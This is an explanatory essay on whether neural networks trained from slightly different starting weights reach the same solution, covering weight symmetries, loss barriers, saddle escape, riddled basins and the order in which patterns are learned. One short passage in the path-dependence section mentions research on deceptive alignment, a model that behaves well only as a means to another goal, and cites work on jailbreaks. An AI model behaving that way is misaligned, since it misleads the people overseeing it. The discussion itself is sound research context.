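# Do small differences at initialisation lead neural networks to structurally similar solutions?

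## What it means for two trained networks to have the same solution

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them little by little until the network does its task well. Training the same network twice on the same data, from two different random starts, usually produces two networks of about the same accuracy. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2020) reports a mean accuracy of 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, for a small image classifier, ResNet-20, trained from three random starts.

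The weights, however, look unrelated. Fort and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, treated the weights of each trained image classifier as one long vector and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity between classifiers trained from different starting weights was close to 0.

Whether two such runs learned the same thing is an old question. Li and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether networks with similar performance share largely the same features or have very different ones that happen to work equally well. The answer depends on what "the same solution" means, and it can mean at least five things:

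1. The networks have the same weights, once someone has lined up their interchangeable parts.
2. They lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights that all work well.
3. They make the same predictions on ordinary data.
4. They follow the same rule on unfamiliar data.
5. They carry out the same computation inside.

### How training works and where chance comes in

A network passes its input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

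The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves all the weights a little way downhill:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a minibatch, a small random group of examples. Frankle and colleagues trained their ResNet-20, which had 274,000 weights, for 63,000 steps with 128 images in each minibatch.

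The starting weights (the initialisation), the order of the examples and often changes to the images are chosen at random. A seed is a number that fixes such choices so that someone else can repeat them, but experiments differ in which choices it fixes. Frankle and colleagues held the starting weights fixed and varied the data order and the image changes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied language models in which one seed set both the starting weights and the data order. The seed did not fix the hardware or software, which can also introduce small numerical differences.

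### The same function with different weights

A tiny network shows why unrelated weights prove little. It has one input x and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁x) + a₂ ReLU(w₂x)

With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and a₁ = a₂ = 1, the network computes the absolute value of x. For x = 3, the first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 0, so the output is 3. For x = −3, the first gives 0 and the second gives 3, so the output is again 3.

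Swapping the neurons, so that w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, leaves the output the same for every x, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. But the weight vector (w₁, w₂, a₁, a₂) changes from (1, −1, 1, 1) to (−1, 1, 1, 1), and the cosine between those two vectors is 0. By that measure the networks are unrelated, although they compute the same function.

A symmetry is a change to the weights that doesn't change the function the network computes. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer is one symmetry, and it gives a layer of ten neurons 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Rescaling is another. Doubling w₁ and halving a₁ doesn't change the function, because ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formulas for hidden layers of any width. Entezari, Sedghi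 and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that reordering matters more than rescaling when comparing real runs, since SGD tends to balance the sizes of the weights but is equally likely to produce any ordering.

Sameness up to symmetry is a strict standard because networks that meet it agree on every possible input. Similar networks can fail to meet it even after weight matching, which reorders one network's neurons to line up with the other's. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 wide ResNet-20s from different initialisation seeds, matched them in pairs and blended 10% of one network's weights into the other. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average, whereas blending identical weights would have changed nothing.

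### Barriers and basins

The second sense of sameness is looser. Researchers picture the loss as a landscape, with a position for every setting of the weights and a height for the loss there. They then ask whether two trained networks lie in the same valley. The usual test is to walk in a straight line from one network to the other and see whether the loss rises on the way. Entezari and colleagues define the barrier between networks θ₁ and θ₂ as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

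L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))

The first term is the loss of a network whose weights are an average of the two networks' weights, in the proportion α to 1 − α. The rest is the loss that network would have if loss changed linearly between the two original networks.

For example, suppose the data for the two absolute-value networks consist of x = 1 and x = −1, both with the correct answer 1, and the loss is the mean squared error. Both networks fit the data perfectly, so the loss at each end is 0. The blend has input weights 2α − 1 and 1 − 2α, so its output is |2α − 1| on both examples and its loss is (1 − |2α − 1|)². The loss is 0.25 a quarter of the way along and 1 halfway, where both input weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. The barrier is therefore 1, even though the two networks compute the same function. Swapping one network's neurons back removes the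 barrier.

When the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues measured error rates instead of loss and treated any barrier under 2% as zero. Their version of the barrier subtracts the average of the two endpoints, and Kiss and colleagues still used that form in 2026. It gives the same result as Entezari and colleagues' formula when the endpoints have equal loss. But if the losses are 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss changes linearly between them, the older formula gives a barrier of 0.1 and Entezari and colleagues' formula gives 0.

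The path between two solutions has to be straight because curved paths are too easy to find. A network with one input weight w, one output weight a and no ReLU correctly maps 1 to 1 whenever aw = 1, so w = 10, a = 0.1 is a solution, and so is w = 0.1, a = 10. The curve aw = 1 connects the two with zero error throughout. But at the midpoint of the straight line between them, both weights are 5.05, so the output is about 25.5 and the squared error is about 600. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) derives examples in which the barrier between two minima has no upper limit.

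A basin is a region of low loss in which the loss stays low along the straight line between any two solutions. Two networks with a clear barrier between them are in different basins, but *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that inferring a shared basin from a zero barrier takes extra assumptions. The word also has an older use in the study of dynamical systems, where a basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to one outcome. The barrier test instead compares the points where two runs end.

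### Predictions, rules and computations

The other three senses of "same solution" do not compare weights. Two networks with equal accuracy can still make different predictions, even on ordinary data. If two classifiers are each right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on entirely different examples, they disagree on 20% of the examples. If they agree on nearly everything, the examples may just have been easy, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

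Two networks can also agree on ordinary data while using different rules. If every red object in the training pictures is round and no other object is, a network could pick out these objects by colour or by shape, and only a red square or a blue ball would separate the two rules. Inputs drawn in the same way as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from it in a way that separates such rules are called out-of-distribution. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) found that models differing only in their random seed could perform alike on ordinary tests but differently on stress tests. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this point to medical imaging, warning that such variation between seeds can undermine a claim that one model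 is better than another.

In the fifth sense, two networks have the same solution if they get their answers in the same way. One way to check is to look in both networks for the same circuits, which are small sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Another, which takes less work, is to give both networks the same inputs and compare the activity of their neurons. The result depends on which differences the measure ignores. Nearly every measure ignores the order of the neurons, and many ignore rotations too. Klabunde and colleagues describe a dispute over measures that ignore any invertible linear change. One reason to ignore such a change is that the next layer could undo it. But when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, almost any two networks can count as equivalent under these measures.

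Klabunde and colleagues reason that if two networks give clearly different outputs, their activity must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similar outputs, however, can come from quite different activity. The distance between two networks' weights is also not always a reliable guide to whether they share a basin. Kwok and colleagues found that this distance tracked the barrier closely in some settings but not in general.

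### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to "the details of the training process and training dynamics". At the high extreme, the circuits a network happens to learn early differ from run to run, survive to the end of training and shape everything learned after them. At the low extreme, different runs produce much the same result whatever they learned first, and late training often destroys early circuits and replaces them. Hebbar and Hubinger take no firm view on which extreme is closer to the truth. They also stress that path dependence covers several properties, which they only hypothesise occur together. One could well occur without another. For instance, nearly every random initialisation might lead to the same result, while a deliberate intervention early in training still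 led to a different one.

The answer matters for judging a model without examining it directly. Under high path dependence, a check halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model, but another run is a poor one. Under low path dependence, the reverse is true. Hebbar and Hubinger left open whether the two kinds of prediction trade off in this way. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2022) considered both cases to estimate how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only as a means to some other goal. For high path dependence, he traced the steps by which training might reach such a model, and for low path dependence, he compared the finished models by simplicity and speed. Chang and colleagues found that safety-test results from one run carried over only partly to another run on the same data.

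### Trees and small starts

"Tree-like" has two meanings here. It can describe a single network that divides into modules (groups of parts that work mostly among themselves), which divide into smaller modules. It can also describe a family of training runs that share a route up to a branching point, a stage at which a small change in the weights decides which of several solutions a run reaches. Hebbar and Hubinger sketch a simple case of the second kind, in which learning feature A first leads to C, learning feature B first leads to D, and no network ends up with both C and D. Networks without internal hierarchy could still form such a family, and runs that never branch could all arrive at the same hierarchical network.

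The word "small" causes a similar confusion. It can describe the difference between two runs' starting weights, even when the weights themselves are of normal size, or it can describe the scale of all the starting weights in a single run. Kwok and colleagues studied small differences, which they measured relative to the usual size of the starting weights. They found that changing a single weight early in training could be enough to make two runs diverge.

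The scale of the starting weights can by itself have a large effect on test accuracy. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier from starting weights of many scales, using SGD with a low learning rate and minibatches of 128. Training accuracy was above 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. With Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, the gap between the best and worst scales shrank to 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned version of SGD it vanished. Each figure in the main comparison is an average over ten seeds, which isolates the effect of scale, but two runs at the same scale could still have learned quite different things.

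## Theory of how a tiny difference can select the outcome

A network with two weights and no ReLU, whose output is abx, is enough to show how a tiny starting difference can select the outcome. If the correct output is x and the only training example is x = 1, a natural choice of loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. At a = b = 0 the loss is ½ but the gradient is still zero, so a run started exactly there would never move. Near that point, the loss is below ½ if a and b have the same sign and above ½ if they have opposite signs. A point with zero gradient, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, is called a saddle. A layered network with very small starting weights begins close to a saddle.

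### Outcomes that differ only in sign

The path away from the saddle is easiest to work out for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The two weights follow

da/dt = (1 − ab)b and db/dt = (1 − ab)a

Adding the equations shows that a + b grows at the rate 1 − ab, and subtracting them shows that a − b shrinks at that rate. Near the saddle the rate is about 1, so a + b grows like eᵗ while a − b decays. The sum never changes sign, and its initial sign determines where the run ends. A run from (0.001, 0.001) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (−0.001, −0.001) ends at (−1, −1). The two runs start about 0.003 apart and end about 2.8 apart.

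Only a run with a = −b exactly converges to the saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) restates the general result that random starts avoid saddles of this kind with probability one, although plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to get past a series of them.

The choice between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) does not affect the function, because (−1)(−1)x is x. The two networks are therefore the same solution in the strictest sense, and flipping the signs of both weights in one network removes the barrier of ½ between them.

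*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a network starting near zero must move toward a positive or negative sign before it can learn anything, and calls this step symmetry breaking. In the paper's simulations, which added random noise to gradient descent, the loss stayed on a wide plateau at first.

Identical neurons pose the same problem, since they receive identical gradients and stay identical. *Beyond Signal Propagation* (2020) describes an image classifier that started with identical features and failed to train when nothing in the training was random. Either a little dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, or the tiny numerical variations of a graphics processor was enough to let it train. Its test accuracy then matched that of a network with a normal random start. The network needed some small difference to begin learning, but it didn't need a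 particular one to reach that accuracy.

### Outcomes that follow different rules

The choice can change the function when the training data leave the rule open. Take a network with two inputs and the output

f(x₁, x₂) = a₁ᵏx₁ + a₂ᵏx₂

The exponent k represents depth, as if each input passed through a chain of k equal weights. In training, both inputs and the target always equal 1, so the loss is ½(a₁ᵏ + a₂ᵏ − 1)². The network can reach zero loss by relying on x₁, x₂ or any mixture of the two.

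Let e = 1 − a₁ᵏ − a₂ᵏ be the remaining error. Under gradient flow each weight follows

daᵢ/dt = k e aᵢᵏ⁻¹

Suppose the run starts at (0.010, 0.011). For k = 1, both weights grow at the same speed, so their difference stays at 0.001 and the inputs end with shares of 49.95% and 50.05%.

For k = 2 the equation is daᵢ/dt = 2e aᵢ. Dividing by aᵢ gives d(ln aᵢ)/dt = 2e for both weights, so ln a₁ − ln a₂ is constant and the ratio a₂/a₁ stays at 1.1. At the end the squares add up to 1 and have the ratio 1.21, so the shares are 1/2.21 and 1.21/2.21, or about 45% and 55%.

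For k = 3 the equation is daᵢ/dt = 3e aᵢ². Dividing by aᵢ² gives d(1/aᵢ)/dt = −3e, which is again the same for both weights, so 1/a₁ − 1/a₂ stays constant. At the start it is 100 − 90.9, or about 9.1. The larger weight ends close to 1, so 1/a₁ ends at about 10.1 and a₁ at about 0.099. Cubing a₁ gives a share of about 0.1% for x₁ and 99.9% for x₂.

The cases k = 2 and k = 3 differ because both weights grow by the same percentage at any moment when k = 2, while the larger weight grows by a larger percentage when k = 3. With k = 3, each 1/aᵢ falls by 3 per unit of time early on, when e is close to 1. After about 30 units, a₂ is near 1 and a₁ has only reached about 0.1. Almost no error remains by then, so a₁ can barely grow further.

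The three trained networks agree on every input with x₁ = x₂ and come apart on others:

| k | Constant during training | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₁ − a₂ | 1 | 0.4995 | 0.5005 |
| 2 | a₁/a₂ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1/a₁ − 1/a₂ | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

For the same k, starting from (0.011, 0.010) instead of (0.010, 0.011) reverses the shares. For k = 2, the outputs for (1, 0) are 0.55 in one run and 0.45 in the other. For k = 3, they are 0.999 and 0.001, so changing each starting weight by 0.001 produces opposite rules. The barrier between the two networks is less than 0.00001 for k = 2 and about 0.22 for k = 3. No reordering can remove the larger barrier, because a₁ and a₂ belong to different inputs and swapping them changes the function.

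The scale of the starting weights also matters. A start of (0.50, 0.55) has the same 10% gap, but for k = 3 it ends with shares of about 39% and 61%. The outcome varies smoothly with the starting weights. Equal weights end in an even split, and (0.01000, 0.01001) ends at about 44% and 56%. Smaller starting weights narrow the range of starts that give a mixed outcome, so a smaller gap is enough to give one input a share of nearly 100%.

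*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) finds the same dependence on depth in larger networks without ReLU, when the weights start close to zero. As the weights escape the saddle, their size grows exponentially in networks with two layers of weights, as it does for k = 2. With more layers, it follows a power law that would reach infinity at a finite time, as 1/(3(T − t)) does at time T for k = 3. In the worked example, T is about 30.3 for the larger weight and 33.3 for the smaller.

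*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) analyses linear networks with three or more layers, where L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) can put a ridge of higher loss between a solution that lacks a feature and a better one that has it. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a three-layer network of 170 weights on data with two features. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs (passes through the data) from a random start. It took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second feature when it started from weights that held only one, and more than 10,000 to learn both when it started from weights that held neither.

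The waiting time depended on the noise in SGD, and the logarithm of the waiting time rose in proportion to one over the learning rate. So a starting point can determine the outcome for a long time, but not permanently. But Ersoy and Wiesner prepared the trapped starts deliberately, and the random start avoided the trap, so this is weaker evidence about tiny differences.

### Shares among neurons

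The worked example gives each input its own weight. In an ordinary hidden layer, many neurons can do the same job, and a starting difference can decide how they divide it. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer that learn a linear function of random inputs. With four or more neurons, infinitely many arrangements fit the function exactly, including ones whose neurons point in unrelated directions. Starting from small weights, SGD turns every neuron until it points almost exactly along the target function's direction or directly against it.

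The starting weights still affect how much of the work each neuron does. Tsikouras and colleagues compute a number for each neuron from its start:

G = ½(|a| + the part of w that points in the neuron's final direction)

Here w is the neuron's vector of input weights and a is its output weight. Among neurons that end up pointing in the same direction, each neuron's share of the total strength is proportional to G². The shares form while the network's output is still negligible. After that, the neurons grow by nearly the same percentage at each step, so the shares hardly change, as in the k = 2 example.

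In 20 runs at each of three widths (4, 16 and 64 neurons), the predicted and final shares had a correlation of at least 0.948 on a logarithmic scale, although all neurons began with equal strength. Differences in the shares barely affect the function, because neurons that point the same way respond to the same inputs and only their total matters. Two runs with different shares compute nearly the same function on all inputs, and their neurons point in the same directions, but their weights differ even after the neurons are reordered. The proof covers only linear targets and small starting weights.

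In other networks, one neuron can end up learning the whole target. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) considers eight neurons that start with the same direction and the same contribution to the output, and have to learn a single ReLU feature. They differ only in how each divides its strength between its input weights w and its output weight a. Rescaling is a symmetry, so this division doesn't affect the starting function. But gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant for every neuron, just as it keeps a² − b² constant in the two-weight network, so the division continues to affect training.

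If all eight neurons have the same value of a² − ‖w‖², they stay identical and each ends with an eighth of the feature. If one has a large positive value and the others have equally large negative ones, the neuron with the positive value ends with the whole feature and the contributions of the other seven fall to zero. That neuron turns towards the feature quickly because its large output weight passes more of the error back to its input weights. Once it fits the target, too little error is left to turn the others.

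Both networks learn the same function. Whether they have the same internal structure depends on whether eight identical neurons count as one feature or eight, and most methods of comparing activity would show little difference between the networks. The starting weights in Wang's proof are also far apart, since the result requires a large imbalance. The example mainly shows that two networks with identical starting functions can still develop differently.

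### Pitchforks and the feature lottery

If a = b = z in the two-weight network, the equations of motion reduce to dz/dt = z − z³. The value z = 0 is unstable, and z = 1 and z = −1 are stable. This is a case of the pitchfork bifurcation, a standard description of how one symmetrical state gives way to two alternatives. Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, writes it as

dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise, with α > 0

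where ε measures the departure from the symmetrical state, β is a quantity that changes during training and β_c is its critical value. Below β_c, any small departure shrinks back to zero. Above β_c, it grows until the cubic term stops it at one of two values, ±√((β − β_c)/α) if there is no noise. Noise or a tiny initial departure decides the sign.

Yang derives the critical value for a clustering model attached to a network's activations z, which it measures without affecting them. The model describes the activations as K clusters of equal width, and β is one over the variance of each cluster. In the symmetrical state all the cluster centres sit together at the mean. For moving the centres apart along a direction in which the activations have variance σ², the curvature of the loss is

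(β/K)(1 − βσ²)

Positive curvature pushes the centres back together, and negative curvature drives them further apart. The sign changes first along the direction of greatest variance, so

β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov z)

where λ_max(Cov z), the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, is the variance in that direction. If it is 4, the centres begin to separate when β passes 0.25. In other words, they separate when the clusters become narrower than the spread of the data.

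Just above β_c the departure grows very slowly, so a visible change can come long after β passes β_c. Yang trained small transformers on addition modulo 97. β passed β_c at about step 37, but the networks did not answer unseen sums correctly until about step 8,900. Without weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, β passed β_c just as early, but none of the three runs learned to answer unseen sums correctly within 50,000 steps.

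When there are many centres, all of them become unstable together and each must take a direction. Yang expected the features in a sparse autoencoder to do the same. A sparse autoencoder is a dictionary of directions that researchers fit to a model's activations so that a few entries at a time can rebuild each activation. Yang used activations from layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and a dictionary of 2,048 entries, 64 of them active for each token (a word or piece of a word). For each entry, Yang took the 100 tokens that activated it most and measured its purity, the share of those tokens that belonged to the most common part of speech among them. An entry that responds only to nouns has a purity of 1, and one that responds at random has a purity of about 0.22.

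At step 1,000 of 20,000, the rank correlation between an entry's current and final purity was 0.41, averaged over three runs. The tenth of entries with the highest purity at that step ended with an average of 0.82, and the lowest tenth ended with 0.47. In one run the average over all active entries was 0.58, which is a fairer baseline for the early ranking than 0.22. The correlation was only 0.03 at step 46 and 0.16 at step 261, where Yang places the onset of the bifurcation, and it rose to 0.88 by step 10,000.

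Neither word frequency nor dictionary size alone explains the correlation. Entries that respond mainly to one frequent word could score high throughout, but the correlation stayed between 0.37 and 0.51 when Yang grouped entries by the frequency of their words. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 across dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 entries.

Yang calls this a feature lottery, but the name overstates the result. The correlation of 0.41 at 5% of training leaves most of the final ranking unexplained. The purity of the nearly untrained entries predicted almost nothing, so the experiment does not link the outcome to small differences at initialisation. It also follows entries within single runs, without comparing the sets of features that different runs find. The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout, so the results concern the dictionary's features and not the language model's training.

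### Riddled basins

In the two-weight network, nearly every start has a neighbourhood in which all starts lead to the same outcome, so a precise enough measurement of the start would predict the outcome. In dynamical systems, a set of starts with the same outcome is called a basin. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it contains a positive volume of starts that lead elsewhere, so no measurement of a start in it, however precise, is enough to predict the outcome.

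Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, studied riddling in a network with two neurons and four weights:

f(x) = ½[v₁ tanh(√2 u₁x) + v₂ tanh(√2 u₂x)]

The function tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Ly and Gong trained the network on eight random data points with gradient descent, using all eight at every step, so training involved no randomness after the start. The two main outcomes were w₁ = w₂ and w₁ = −w₂, where wᵢ = (uᵢ, vᵢ) denotes the weights of neuron i. At high learning rates, some runs diverged to infinity instead.

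Neurons with equal weights receive equal gradients, so a run that reaches w₁ = w₂ stays there. At a learning rate of 2.7, u and v keep changing chaotically in such a run. On average this motion draws nearby runs towards w₁ = w₂, but it can push them away for short periods. Ly and Gong saw such a push in 28.9% of 32-step stretches and 0.7% of 512-step stretches. A run that escapes this way can end at w₁ = −w₂ or diverge. The chaotic motion keeps returning close to the places where runs escape, so starting points that lead elsewhere are scattered throughout the basin of w₁ = w₂.

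To measure the effect, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks for each of many starting distances ε and counted the fraction of pairs, p(ε), that reached different outcomes. For small ε this fraction follows

p(ε) ∝ ε^φ

where φ is the uncertainty exponent. Halving the fraction means dividing ε by 2^(1/φ). With a smooth boundary between basins φ is 1, so halving ε is enough. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, gave φ = 0.0126 at a learning rate of 2.5. In that case 1/φ is about 79.4, and 2 to that power is about 8 × 10²³, so halving the uncertainty takes almost 24 orders of magnitude more precision. Ordinary double-precision numbers carry only about 16 significant digits. The later version uses a learning rate of 2.7 and gives φ = 0.080, which corresponds to a factor of about 5,800, or almost 4 orders of magnitude.

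The two main outcomes are much less different than this unpredictability suggests. If both neurons have the weights (u, v), the output is

½[v tanh(√2 ux) + v tanh(√2 ux)] = v tanh(√2 ux)

If the second neuron has (−u, −v) instead, the output is

½[v tanh(√2 ux) − v tanh(−√2 ux)] = v tanh(√2 ux)

Both outcomes allow the same family of functions, and flipping the signs of one neuron turns one outcome into the other. Which one a run reaches is unpredictable, but the choice is like that between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the two-weight network. Because the chaotic motion continues, two runs that stop at the same step may still have different values of u and v and so compute different functions, but both functions belong to the same family. Divergence is a real difference in outcome, but it is a failure to learn rather than another way of solving the task.

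The learning rate is also unusually large for this small network. Ly and Gong found no riddling at a rate of 0.1, and a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1. The two-weight network helps explain why large steps matter. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)². At a learning rate of 0.01, each step changes it by at most 0.01% on the way from a small start to (1, 1). At a rate near 1 or above, a single step can change it so much that its starting value no longer indicates where training will end.

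*Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) derives the exact step size at which convergence fails for factorisation problems like ab = 1. It proves that, close to this step size, the solution a run reaches depends sensitively on where it starts. Every solution of ab = 1 computes the same function, however, so the start again affects only the weights a run reaches, not its behaviour. The 2026 version of the paper contrasts this chaotic sensitivity with stable training at smaller step sizes, and also reports chaos in deep ReLU networks trained on real data.

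A learning rate that is extreme for one network can be normal for another, because its effect depends on how sharply the loss curves. In their main deep-network experiment, Ly and Gong used a learning rate of 0.1 to train a network with 12,036 weights to recognise handwritten digits. They gave half the training images wrong labels. They fixed the data order and ran some of the training on ordinary processors, where repeating a run gives exactly the same result. They grouped the trained networks by which neurons in the last hidden layer had shrunk to zero, and found 1,772 different outcomes from a 255 × 255 grid of starting points.

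Around one of these starts, the chance that two nearby runs reached different outcomes stayed about the same as ε varied over ten orders of magnitude, which gives φ = 0.000 ± 0.002. Even changes to the last binary digit of a weight led 47.7% of pairs to different outcomes. But neurons in one layer are interchangeable, so networks that have lost the same number of neurons may be reordered copies of each other, and the figure of 1,772 may greatly overstate the number of different solutions.

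Comparing predictions avoids this problem and makes the deep-network results more relevant than the four-weight model. Networks from nearby starts gave different predictions on about 2.9% of inputs, and moving the starts closer together did not reduce this figure. Reordering neurons cannot explain these disagreements. Average test accuracy on the grid was 97.6%, excluding runs whose weights collapsed towards zero, so the disagreements can fall only on a small set of images. The disagreements show that the functions differ, but not that the networks use different rules or circuits.

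Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 networks in all and found similar behaviour with other architectures, datasets and training methods, including training without wrong labels. Lower learning rates made outcomes reproducible but worsened performance in most settings they tested. The sensitivity therefore also occurs at learning rates that people would use in practice.

It is less certain that riddling is the cause in deep networks, and Ly and Gong propose it only as a candidate. Ordinary chaos could produce the same flat curve. The classifier trained for about 14,000 steps, long enough for a difference growing by 0.2% per step to become about a trillion times larger. Every starting difference in the tested range could then reach full size before training ended. If chaos is the cause, enough extra precision would make the outcome predictable, whereas no finite precision would in a riddled basin.

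## Theory of why different starts can learn the same things in the same order

In the two-input example, both inputs predicted the target equally well, so a difference of 0.001 between the starting weights could determine which rule the network learned. Most datasets contain some patterns that are much stronger than others. Networks can learn a strong pattern so much faster than a weak one that they learn the patterns in the same order from different small starting weights.

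### One curve for each pattern

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLU. With two layers the output is

ŷ = W₂W₁x

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but it would learn them differently. In the layered network the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other, as in the two-weight network abx.

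Training depends on the correlations between inputs and outputs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix of these correlations into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. If c is the strength with which the network represents a mode so far, then

τ dc/dt = 2c(s − c)

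where τ is one over the learning rate. While c is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s. Growth slows as c approaches s, which makes the whole curve S-shaped. To rise from a small value ε to within ε of s, c needs the time

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

Doubling s roughly halves this time, whereas halving ε adds only about 0.7τ/s.

The formula assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, a very small learning rate, and small initial weights with equal strength in both layers. It also assumes that each mode begins in its own direction in the hidden layer. Random initial weights break this last condition, so the modes interfere. In simulations with 32 items and 1,000 features, linear networks with small random initial weights still roughly followed the predicted curves, and so did a network with tanh neurons. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that the tanh result probably depends on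 the task.

The order also depends on having more than one layer. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) showed that with a single weight matrix, a mode starting from zero grows as s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where s is its final strength, so strong and weak modes reach any given fraction of their final strength at the same time.

### A tree of four items

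Suppose a network has to list the features of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each item has its own input neuron. The items form a tree with one feature per node: all four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). That makes seven features. Counting the features that each pair of items shares gives the similarity matrix:

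| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For instance, multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, −1, −1) gives (3, 3, −3, −3), so the eigenvalue is 3. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues. If every mode starts at a strength of 0.001, the equation for c gives these times:

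| Pattern across the items | Meaning | Eigenvalue | s | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | What all items share | 7 | 2.65 | 1.49τ |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Animals or plants | 3 | 1.73 | 2.15τ |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | Canary or salmon | 1 | 1 | 3.45τ |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | Oak or rose | 1 | 1 | 3.45τ |

With only the first mode, the network gives every item the average features: 1 for growing, 0.5 for moving and 0.25 for flying. For the canary, the second mode raises moving to 1 and lowers roots to 0, but the network still gives 0.5 for both flying and swimming. The canary–salmon mode then raises flying to 1 and lowers swimming to 0.

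A different start could reverse the order. If the animal–plant split starts at a strength of 0.001, the canary–salmon split would have to start about 13 times as strong to reach half strength as early. If the animal–plant split starts at 0.000001, the canary–salmon split would have to start about 250 times as strong. Such large ratios are unlikely in a wide hidden layer, where each mode's initial strength combines many random weights, so networks with sufficiently small random starts almost always learn the broad split before the fine ones.

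Because the two fine splits both have eigenvalue 1, the order in which they are learned depends on the initial weights. If one starts twice as strong as the other, it reaches half strength about 0.35τ earlier. The splits can also mix, because (1, −1, 1, −1) is another eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. A run may therefore begin by separating the canary and oak from the salmon and rose, a grouping that isn't in the tree. But with at least four hidden neurons, the network goes on to learn both fine splits, so the runs differ only briefly, during these last splits, and all end with the same function.

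The shared tree comes from the data. Saxe and colleagues analysed features that pass down a family tree with occasional random changes, and found that broader divisions have larger singular values. If the items are arranged in a ring, the modes are waves around the ring. Broad divisions don't always come first, even in a tree. In the 2018 analysis, finer categories gained the advantage when the similarity between them was negative. Giving each of the four items more features of its own doesn't reverse the order. With ten each, the eigenvalues are 16, 12, 10 and 10, so the broad split still comes before the finer ones, but by a smaller margin.

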